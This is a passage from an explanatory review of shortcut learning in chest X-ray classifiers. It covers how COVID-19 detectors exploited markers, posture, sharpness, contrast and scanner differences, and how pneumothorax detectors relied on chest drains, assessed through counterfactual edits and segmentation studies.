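The COVID-19 generators made several kinds of change at once. They often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and they altered the brightness of the image borders. They also made both lungs cloudier when adding COVID-19 and clearer when removing it. Radiologists look for this kind of cloudiness, so the generators had learned something about the disease as well as the artifacts.

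The Allen School article stated that the classifiers "ignored clinically significant indicators", but the preprint acknowledges that the classifier may use genuine signs of COVID-19. It treats the changes in the lungs as evidence that a neural network can learn such signs from these data.

### Whether the classifier used what the generators changed

The CycleGAN's training does not involve the classifier. Its generators learn how two collections of images differ, and the classifier may use all of those differences, a few of them, or others that the generators missed.

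A CycleGAN's output closely follows the make-up of the image collections it is trained on, as an experiment with brain scans shows. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGANs to convert one type of MRI scan into another, which should not affect whether a tumour is present. Half of the source scans contained tumours. They assembled eleven versions of the target collection, with tumours in 0% to 100% of the scans, and trained a CycleGAN on each. The more tumours the target collection contained, the more often a separate classifier found them in the converted scans. When the target collection had none, the CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans of patients who had them.

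This behaviour was useful to DeGrave and colleagues because they wanted differences between the collections to appear. But their positive and negative patients also differed in age, sex and X-ray projection, and a generator could have altered signs of those too.

The researchers had the classifier score the generated images. Its AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the NIH–GitHub dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the Valencia one. AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that the ranking had reversed, with X-rays converted from positive to negative now usually scoring lower than those converted from negative to positive. DeGrave told Physics World that the classifiers therefore "looked at" the things the generators were changing.

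This is a reasonable reply to the objection that a CycleGAN is trained without any information about the classifier, because the reversal could easily have failed to happen. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary CycleGAN on X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia from a single dataset, and its images changed their classifier's prediction only 37.75% of the time. The rate rose to 94.68% when they added a loss that penalised the generators whenever a converted image failed to change the prediction.

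The COVID-19 generators had no such penalty and still reversed the ranking. Perhaps the two sources differed in so many obvious ways that the classifier and the generators were bound to learn some of the same differences. Longer training may also have helped, since the COVID-19 generators made 1,000 to 3,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 in *GANterfactual*.

The reversal still can't show how much each change contributed. Suppose converting an image raises its score from −12 to 6. The marker might account for 14 of those 18 units and the lungs for 4, or the marker for 4 and the lungs for 14. The converted image and its score would be the same either way.

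The preprint also makes the stronger claim that the CycleGAN altered most of the features the classifier used. This doesn't follow, since a change to one heavily weighted feature could reverse the prediction. The visible changes may not be the important ones. Dack and Dai could identify an X-ray's source from the brightness and texture of the lungs, and a generator can alter these without anyone noticing. A better test would have copied the marker, the lungs and the borders from each generated image into the original, one at a time.

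Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generated counterfactual images in general because the method uses one black box to explain another. If editing an image changes the prediction, the cause could be the classifier's reliance on a cue or something peculiar to the generator.

Kelly and colleagues' own method does not use a generator. It starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased. It extracts a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the diagnosis from the diseased image, then shifts the values in a patch of the healthy image towards those pixels until the classification changes. They tested it on brain scans and photographs of skin. The method removes the uncertainty about the generator, but it too finds a change sufficient to alter the diagnosis and does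 not measure how much each cue contributed to the original score.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues also edited X-rays by hand, which let them change one thing at a time. They took a positive and a negative image, swapped the patches containing the laterality markers, and recorded how each score changed. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

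The researchers also tested posture. The shoulders tended to touch the upper edge of the image in positive X-rays and to sit slightly lower in negative ones. The researchers copied the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into the top corners of the same image, and compared the effect with that of moving random patches there.

The scores below are in log odds, with the equivalent probabilities of COVID-19 beside them. The figures in the last column come from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random patches with a larger effect than the edit.

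| Edit | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives negative marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 |
| Negative image receives positive marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Shoulders moved up in another negative image | −8.75 | −3.33 | 0.02% | 3.5% | 6 |
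| Positive image, marker not highlighted by the saliency map | 6.26 | 6.35 | 99.8% | 99.8% | about 900 |
| Negative image, marker not highlighted by the saliency map | −1.78 | −1.77 | 14.4% | 14.6% | about 250 |

Replacing the laterality marker in the first positive image with one typical of negative images cut the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. None of the random patches had as large an effect, so pasting alone doesn't explain the drop. The network still gave the patient a 98.8% chance of having COVID-19, because the rest of the image outweighed the new marker by 4.37 log-odds units.

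Some of this remaining evidence may come from diseased lungs, and some may come from the borders, patient posture or texture in images from the positive source. The swap cannot separate these sources of evidence. Later teams tried to separate them by masking the lungs or their surroundings.

In the negative image, by contrast, the pasted marker raised the score by 13.85 units, taking the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. Fifty percent is well above what the network should predict for an uninformative image. Only 0.3% of the NIH–GitHub images and 1.6% of the Valencia images showed COVID-19, so a well-calibrated model with nothing else to go on would give a score of about −5.9 or −4.1. Four of the random patches raised the score even more, possibly because they overlapped the marker.

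Swapping the markers between the two images moved one image's score by 5.63 units and the other's by 13.85. If each marker added a fixed amount to the score, the two scores would have moved equally far in opposite directions. The background pasted along with the letters may explain part of the difference. Any remaining difference must mean that the marker's effect depends on the rest of the image, in which case no single number can describe how much the network relies on the marker.

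In the other pair of images, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping the markers changed the scores by less than 0.1, although another swap had moved a score by nearly 14 units. These are selected examples, and the preprint doesn't report the average effect across the whole test set or how often a swap reversed the diagnosis. The random patches show that an edit had an unusual effect in one image, but not how common that effect is among patients.

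Moving the shoulders raised the network's score by about 6.5 units in one image and 5.4 in another, but it still classified both as very likely negative. This edit is cruder than a marker swap because it puts the collarbones where no patient has them. But few random patches in the same corners had as large an effect, so posture probably was a cue. The shoulder edit's 6.5 units can't simply be added to the marker's 13.85, because the researchers measured them in different X-rays and did not report making both edits to the same one.

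Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, later used a diffusion-based generator to make the opposite edit, removing the signs of COVID-19 and keeping the rest of the image. They trained their classifier on positive images from BIMCV and negative ones from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and it classified 99.1% of ordinary test images correctly. When they edited 2,774 positive X-rays this way, the classifier labelled only 5.5% of the results as negative.

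Another classifier, trained on positive and negative images that both came from BIMCV, judged 76.0% of the edited images negative, so the edits had removed much of the visible disease. The rest of the image was therefore enough for the original classifier to diagnose COVID-19 in nearly every case. This is stronger evidence than DeGrave and colleagues' six hand edits that such a detector can work without visible signs of the disease. But the result reflects the combined effect of the marker, the borders, the posture and everything else outside the edited areas, so the marker's own contribution remains unknown.

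Pérez-García and colleagues had to confine their edits to part of the image. When they used a method that could change the whole image, removing COVID-19 also altered the laterality markers and reduced the contrast.

### Why a shortcut can pass an external test

An external test can expose a model that relies on one hospital's style of marker, but cues that look alike at every hospital are harder to catch. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and an image's projection, then tested them on both datasets. All the AUCs were between 0.949 and 0.999, including on the dataset a network had not trained on.

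A COVID-19 detector could therefore recognise men, or AP images, in a new hospital. For this to raise its external score, the trait must also go with COVID-19 in the same direction there. If men are overrepresented among the positive cases in both datasets, a model that gives men higher scores will benefit in both. The preprint's summary of the four sources shows which traits meet this condition:

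| | NIH (negative) | GitHub (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

In both datasets, the share of women is about 8 percentage points lower in the positive source than in the negative one. If every GitHub image counts as positive, ranking patients by sex alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.54 in either dataset. A model that used sex would keep that small advantage in the external test, but that advantage explains little of an AUC of 0.76.

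The association between projection and COVID-19 is reversed between the two datasets. AP images are less common in the GitHub repository than in the NIH collection, but far more common in BIMCV-COVID-19+ than in PadChest. A model that learned from the NIH–GitHub dataset to associate PA images with COVID-19 would get an AUC of about 0.57 on that dataset from projection alone, but about 0.23 on the Valencia dataset. A model that learned from the Valencia dataset to associate AP images with COVID-19 would get 0.77 on that dataset and 0.43 on the NIH–GitHub dataset. Networks can recognise projection in images from any source, but between these two datasets it is more likely to have contributed to the fall in AUC than to have hidden a shortcut.

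Age can also serve as a shortcut. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that detects that a patient is elderly and predicts COVID-19 from that. In the NIH–GitHub dataset, patients from the positive source were ten years older on average than those from the negative source. In the Valencia data they were four years younger, so the prediction would fail.

Posture may be a better candidate than any of these. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each source and report that patient positioning differs between the positive and negative averages in both datasets. Together with the shoulder edits, this suggests that posture contributed to the external score, though they don't estimate how much.

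They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that about half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and that cues such as sex and posture may account for some of the rest. The network trained on the Valencia images kept 40% of its AUC above chance, which is already a minority. The one trained on the NIH–GitHub images kept 53%, so for that network the conclusion depends on how much those cues contributed.

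If part of the other 47% disappeared because the Valencia patients had milder disease, the network may have used real signs of COVID-19 that many of those patients did not have. The researchers could have measured how well the network performed without sex, age and posture by comparing positive and negative patients in the external dataset matched on all three, but the preprint reports no such test.

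## COVID-19 detectors after markers and surroundings are removed

Many teams used lung segmentation to remove markers, text and wires that a COVID-19 detector might rely on. One network outlines the lungs, a program blacks out or crops away everything else, and a second network makes the diagnosis. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) recommended this step after estimating that 30% of COVID-19 images contained heart-monitor leads, wires, pacemakers or similar objects. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) still lists wires and pacemakers as a concern.

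Segmentation removes most of these objects, but COVID-19 detectors often kept their suspiciously high scores afterwards. In many datasets, the positive and negative images came from different sources, which also differed in ways that cropping cannot remove, such as contrast and sharpness.

### Diagnosis without the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid the lungs instead, to test how much a network could learn from the surroundings. They used 144 X-rays from the GitHub repository of COVID-19 images and three collections without COVID-19: NIH, CheXpert and a set of children's X-rays from the data-science site Kaggle. They scaled each image so its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide, and trained a network to identify the collection. In most published studies, a network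 that recognised the collection would have appeared to detect COVID-19.

With the largest black square, the network told the GitHub images from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.928, from the CheXpert images with 0.987, and from the children's X-rays with 0.993. It might have been using the images' proportions or contrast, so Maguolo and Nanni cropped the images to a similar shape and evened out the contrast. With these changes and a smaller square, the AUCs were still 0.921, 0.957 and 0.974.

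In a second experiment, the centre was still black, but the labels were "COVID-19" and "not COVID-19", and the negative test images came from a collection absent from the training data. The AUC was only 0.68 when that collection was NIH and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. For the children's X-rays it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided the GitHub images. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. Apparently it had learned to recognise the negative collections in its training data and treated anything unfamiliar as positive. Searching COVID-19 images for a typical marker would not reveal this kind of shortcut.

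Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, removed the lungs more precisely. They used COVIDx, a popular collection that merges five public sources and labels each image as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They made four altered versions of the images, then trained and tested five networks separately on each version. The table shows the accuracy of each network; guessing would score about 33%.

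| Network | Whole image | Only lungs visible | Lungs blacked out | Only rectangles around lungs visible | Rectangles blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 91.3% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | 91.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 91.0% | 81.7% |
| VGG-11 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 89.7% |

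Blacking out the lungs along their outline lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. The black shape still shows how large the lungs are, so the researchers also tried covering them with rectangles, which lowered accuracy by between 3.6 and 10 points.

Most of that loss came from the other two labels. On average, the five networks correctly identified 90% of the COVID-19 cases with whole images and 89% with the rectangles blacked out. The figure fell from 91% to 83% for other pneumonia and from 95% to 87% for normal X-rays. This fits the make-up of COVIDx, whose COVID-19 images came from a different source than the rest.

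More surprisingly, the networks could still distinguish X-rays showing other pneumonia from normal ones well. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) found a possible reason in the RSNA collection, a set of X-rays from a pneumonia-detection contest that forms part of COVIDx. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, they compared the grey levels in X-rays of 1,000 pneumonia patients and 1,000 controls. The two groups formed distinct clusters outside the lungs but differed less inside them, where the disease is.

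Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, raise the usual objection that a network trained on masked images may learn tiny peculiarities it would otherwise have ignored. They accept that Maguolo and Nanni's test proves the datasets are biased, but not that the bias strongly influences a network trained on whole images.

*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) provides stronger evidence on that point. The researchers trained four networks on whole images, taking positive images from COVIDx and negative ones from BIMCV, the Valencia image bank. The networks found 84% to 94% of the COVID-19 cases in new images from the same sources, but only 4% to 8% when the researchers reversed the sources, taking positive images from BIMCV and negative ones from COVIDx.

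The networks trained on the mixed data must have relied heavily on the source of the images. Milder disease in the Valencia patients can't explain a drop that large, because networks trained only on BIMCV images found 59% to 71% of the same cases.

### Lungs without their surroundings

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, did the reverse of the lung-removal experiments, keeping the lungs and removing the rest. Their 2,678 X-rays came from eight sources and were again labelled COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The GitHub repository supplied 83% of the COVID-19 images, and RSNA supplied 98% of the normal images and 86% of the other pneumonia images.

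A segmentation network outlined the lungs, and the researchers redrew the outlines it got wrong. They blacked out everything else in each image, cropped it to the lungs and resized it to 300 by 300 pixels. They trained three networks on whole images and three on the lungs alone. In a separate test, they trained networks of the same designs to identify an image's source instead of the disease.

They report F1 scores, and the table gives the range across the three networks. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and R is recall (the share of true cases found).

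| What the network identifies | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Other pneumonia | 0.90–0.91 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Normal lungs | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Image from the GitHub repository | 0.85–0.89 | 0.61–0.65 |
| Image from RSNA | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89–0.91 |

Segmentation lowered scores most for COVID-19. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the whole-image networks had used "AP Portable" as a sign of severe illness. Their saliency maps support this to some extent, since they often highlighted the upper corners, where such text usually appears. But segmentation also removed the shoulders, the borders and everything else outside the lungs, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the text alone.

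Teixeira and colleagues conclude that a strong bias from the source remained after segmentation, citing an F1 score of 0.91 for RSNA. But RSNA supplied 386 of the 536 test images, so labelling every image "RSNA" would score 0.84. The result for the GitHub repository is better evidence, because the best lung-only network scored 0.65, while labelling every image "GitHub" would score only 0.37.

Even success at identifying an image's source may partly reflect the disease. Most GitHub images show COVID-19 and no RSNA images do, so a network that recognised diseased lungs would also identify the source fairly well. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects.

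They also trained lung-only networks on COVID-19 images from the GitHub repository and tested them on COVID-19 images from two other sources, then swapped the training and test sources. The best network had an average F1 score of 0.74 and an AUC of about 0.9. They take this as evidence that it was identifying COVID-19. However, RSNA supplied most of the negative images in both halves of the experiment, so a network could have scored higher in either direction by recognising RSNA images.

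Dhont and colleagues' version of the test is easier to interpret because they also tested the masked networks on another dataset. They set every pixel outside the lungs to zero, retrained their four networks on COVIDx and tested them on new COVIDx images. Recall was 80% to 87%, compared with 77% to 87% for whole images, and precision was at least 95% either way. But on images from another source, BIMCV, the masked networks' precision was only 61% to 63%, in a test set where half the patients had COVID-19.

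Dhont and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, rather than text or symbols. They had already processed all the images the same way to even out brightness, but this evidently wasn't enough. The lungs' size and shape also remained after masking and could reveal something about the patients. The result rules out text as a necessary cue, but it doesn't show that the whole-image networks ignored text, since the retrained ones may have switched to another cue.

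A looser crop had a similar outcome. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped images to a rectangle around the lungs to reduce the influence of dates, letters and arrows. They trained one network on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. When both kinds of training image came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

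### Detectives for sharpness and contrast

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check a dataset for one suspected cue before training a disease model on it. They applied it to two acquisition differences, sharpness and contrast.

To build a sharpness detective, the researchers took 46,894 X-rays labelled as normal from MIMIC-CXR, randomly split them into two equal groups and altered the sharpness of one group. They then trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because the split was random and all the X-rays were labelled normal, the network had to learn sharpness. They built a contrast detective in the same way.

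Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. In the first test, the detective had to do no better than chance at separating the original positive and negative images, because a better result might mean it was responding to the disease. For the second test, the researchers changed the sharpness or contrast of either all the positive images or all the negative ones, and the detective had to separate the two groups almost perfectly.

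Zhang and colleagues tested detectors of five different designs. Their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first test. On the second, they were 1.00, or 0.00 when the negative images were the altered ones. An AUC of 0.00 also means perfect separation, but with the classes ranked in the opposite order.

The researchers then ran the detectives on four other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 means that positive and negative images differ in the property the detective has learned.

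| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin hospitals | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, a public archive from many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Computer scientists assembled COVIDx, while medical professionals curated the other three datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that those three contain no sharpness or contrast shortcut. This is slightly too strong, because they count an AUC significantly different from 0.5 as a shortcut, and only the Wisconsin sharpness result avoids that. But the deviations from 0.5 are small compared with those in COVIDx, and no larger than on the Henry Ford images, where the same design of sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.56.

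A disease model that Zhang and colleagues trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. One trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets. Sharpness and contrast probably contributed to the COVIDx model's drop in performance, but the detectives don't measure how much, because they test the dataset and not the disease model. The sources in COVIDx also differ in other ways. Neither detective came close to an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx, so neither cue, at least in the form the detectives had learned, could account for the disease model's perfect score by itself.

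These cues would be hard to notice by looking through COVIDx. They are not distinct objects in the image, and sharpness varies within each source as well as between sources. The sharpness detective's AUC of 0.84 means that it ranks about one positive-negative pair in six incorrectly, so the difference in sharpness is a tendency across thousands of images rather than a visible feature of each one.

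Zhang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 also changes the contrast of the lungs, which makes contrast as a cue hard to separate from the disease. A saliency map that highlights the lungs doesn't show which of the two the classifier used. Cropping doesn't help, because the remaining image keeps its contrast and sharpness.

The detectives also distinguished real X-rays from convincing synthetic ones made by an image generator. The contrast detective did so with an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because its predictions can be reversed. Researchers who add synthetic images to only one class of a training set could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

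### When the X-ray machine changes

Sharpness and contrast depend partly on the machine. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the machine from that of the hospital by using two hospitals in the Cantabria region of Spain that had the same model of Fujifilm machine. The second hospital also had machines from Carestream and General Electric (GE).

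The machines differed in their image-processing software, and GE's also had a different response function, which relates the X-ray dose reaching the detector to the pixel value it records. GE's response is linear, so halving the dose halves the pixel value, while the other two machines have a logarithmic response, so halving the dose lowers the value by a fixed amount. Doses of 100, 50 and 25 therefore produce two equal steps in pixel value on the logarithmic machines, but on GE's the first step is twice as large as the second.

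The researchers trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital, then tested it on 94 images from each combination of hospital and machine. The drops in AUC below are relative to its AUC on new Fujifilm images from the first hospital.

| Test images from the second hospital | What differs from the training images | Loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
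| GE | Hospital, image processing and response function | 0.335 |

The network performed no better than chance on the GE images. Changing the hospital but keeping the machine lowered its performance by 0.098. Changing the machine within the second hospital lowered it by a further 0.091 for Carestream and 0.237 for GE.

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.146 between Carestream and GE to the response function, which they rank as the biggest obstacle to generalization. But the comparison can't isolate the response function, because GE's image processing differs from Carestream's too. The ranking is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for this gap (0.111 to 0.171) overlaps with the one for the change of hospital (0.045 to 0.154). There is better evidence that the machine as a whole mattered more than the hospital, at least for GE.

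The researchers also grouped the test images by the features the network extracted from them. The images fell into three clusters, one for each manufacturer. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, and so were images with and without COVID-19. They repeated the analysis on only the central part of each image, to exclude metal markers, and got the same result.

All of this network's training images came from one model of machine, and half of them showed COVID-19, so the network was not using the machine as a shortcut. It failed on GE images because GE machines produced different pixel values for the same anatomy and disease. But its features contained a lot of information about the machine, which could have become a shortcut if the positive and negative training images had come from different machines.

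### Where segmentation still helped

Bassi and Attux, who questioned the lung-removal test, found that segmentation improved results on images from new hospitals. They trained one network with a segmentation stage and one without, and tested both on 150 X-rays, 50 each of normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Accuracy was 78.7% with segmentation and 74% without.

The gain is seven more correct images, 118 instead of 111. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap widely (69.5% to 82.6% and 64.6% to 78.6%). The network with segmentation identified more of the COVID-19 cases (48 instead of 44) and other pneumonia cases (32 instead of 24), but fewer of the normal X-rays (38 instead of 43).

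The external test also had source differences. All its COVID-19 images came from Hannover, through the same GitHub repository that supplied the positive training images, and all its other images came from CheXpert. Any processing typical of the repository could have helped both networks.

Bassi and Attux also suggest why other teams found that segmentation lowered accuracy. Those teams usually tested on images from the same sources as the training data, where shortcuts still help, so removing them lowers the score. This could explain the result of Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), who compared three ways of preparing more than 79,500 X-rays in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*. The version with segmented lungs had the lowest accuracy, 91.5%, but they considered it the most explainable.

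Segmentation may also lower the score by removing signs of disease. For example, many of the hand-drawn outlines that Bassi and Attux used to train their segmentation network leave out the part of the lung behind the heart. An internal test can't distinguish the loss of a shortcut from the loss of medical information. *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) reports that segmentation improves generalization, but its classifier was tested on COVIDx, where differences in sharpness and contrast could have raised the score even with only the lungs visible.

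Dhont and colleagues' results on a second dataset, BIMCV, are more informative. Masking the surroundings raised the share of COVID-19 cases found there from 48% to 64% for one network and from 55% to 71% for another, but lowered it slightly for the other two, from 44% to 43% and from 55% to 51%. Precision rose for all four, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Even with masking, all four scored far lower on these new images than on COVIDx.

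## Pneumothorax detection and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may appear as a thin line with no lung markings beyond it. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let the air out. Drains usually show up clearly on X-rays. Unlike the markers and text on COVID-19 images, they lie inside the chest, so cropping an image to the lungs doesn't reliably remove them.

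A chest drain means that someone has already found and treated the pneumothorax. Hospitals would want a classifier mainly to catch cases that nobody has noticed yet, and those patients have no drain. A classifier that relied on drains would work better on treated patients than on the undiagnosed ones who need it more. There is good evidence that classifiers can learn to rely on drains, but it is less clear how much of the effect comes from the tube itself and how much from things that accompany it, such as heart-monitor leads.

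### Higher scores for patients already treated

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist on the team noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. She then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, compared with 0.87 overall.

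The paper also states that 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, which doesn't fully fit these AUCs. If the researchers compared the images with and without drains against the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images, that average would be 0.91, whereas an overall AUC of 0.87 implies drains in about 59%. This leaves the share of treated patients uncertain but doesn't undermine the gap between the two AUCs.

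Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that positive results were correct 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. Part of this difference comes from the group sizes. For example, if the group without drains were a quarter as large and the same false alarms counted against both groups, a network that found the same share of cases in each would be correct 90% of the time with drains but 69% without. Group size doesn't skew the AUCs in this way, so they are better evidence.

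In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with drains varied. These are the average AUCs after training on 24,000 images:

| Pneumothorax cases with a drain | CheXpert test | NIH test |
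|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap appeared again, but it was nearly twice as large on the NIH images (0.156) as on the CheXpert images (0.080). Both tests used the same networks, which had never trained on NIH images. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test images as well as on what the network has learned.

Other studies have found gaps of different sizes, not all of them large. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on both images and reports, and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial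 classifier on several subgroups, including patients with drains, and found no meaningful loss of performance in any of them.

### Why the gap doesn't identify the drain

Patients with drains differ from other pneumothorax patients in several ways that could make their X-rays easier to classify. They may be sicker, be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine more often, and have more heart-monitor leads and other tubes. Their original lung collapse may also have been larger, although a working drain shrinks it.

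The labels may also be more accurate for patients with drains, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give as one reason for predicting the gap. The NIH labels came from a program that searched radiologists' reports, and some images it labelled as pneumothorax may not show one. If the network had an AUC of 0.94 on all real cases and ranked mislabelled ones no better than chance (0.5), about 39% of the cases without drains would have to be mislabelled to bring their AUC down to 0.77. That rate is high enough that label errors probably don't explain the whole gap, but a lower rate could explain part of it.

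Neither the original study nor the replication reports results for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A network that relies on drains should give false alarms for these patients, whereas one for which treated cases are merely easier to diagnose should not. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that its model was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in patients with and without the condition. This is stronger evidence of reliance on drains than a gap between positive cases with and without them. Still, a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax label may have had a pneumothorax a day earlier, and a small pocket of air that the report didn't mention may remain.

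### Adding and removing drains with FastDiME

An edit can avoid these problems because it compares a patient's X-ray with an altered copy of the same X-ray. Weng and colleagues made such copies with FastDiME, the method behind their pacemaker images. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images, and the model learns to estimate what was added:

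noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. For example, if a is 0.64, the original pixel is 0.5 and the noise is 1.0, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the model estimates the noise as 0.9, reversing the formula gives a clean pixel of (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is close to the original.

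To remove a drain, FastDiME works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the X-ray, but stops at step 160 of 400, so that the patient's anatomy survives.
2. The diffusion model estimates a clean image from the noisy one.
3. A classifier trained to detect drains scores that estimate. The program calculates which pixel changes would lower the drain score and which would keep the image close to the original, then combines the two.
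4. The program removes one step of noise and nudges the image in the combined direction.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Halfway through, the program also starts to confine the edit with an automatic mask. It finds the pixels where the estimated clean image differs from the original by more than a set threshold. It allows changes there and in a small margin around them, and restores the original everywhere else. The mask can change from one step to the next. To add a drain instead, the program raises the drain score.

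An older method, DiME, generated a complete clean image at every step, which took about 12 hours for 1,000 photographs of faces. FastDiME's one-step estimate cut this to 46 minutes.

A second classifier, trained to diagnose the disease, then scores the original and the edited image. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the edit. This classifier isn't used to make the edit, so the generator can't search for pixels that would change the diagnosis.

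Weng and colleagues ran the test for drains in NIH images, pacemakers in CheXpert images and rulers in photographs of skin lesions. All three tests used the design described for pacemakers, in which the object appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% (uninformative) of the positive training cases. The last two columns show the average change in the predicted probability of disease, in percentage points.

| Object and disease | Positive training cases with the object | AUC, test set like the training set | AUC, balanced test set | Object removed | Object added |
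|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −4 | +22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −1 | +10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +1 | +2 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −40 | +26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −14 | +3 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +1 | +2 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | −15 | +20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | −1 | +9 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | +4 | +3 |

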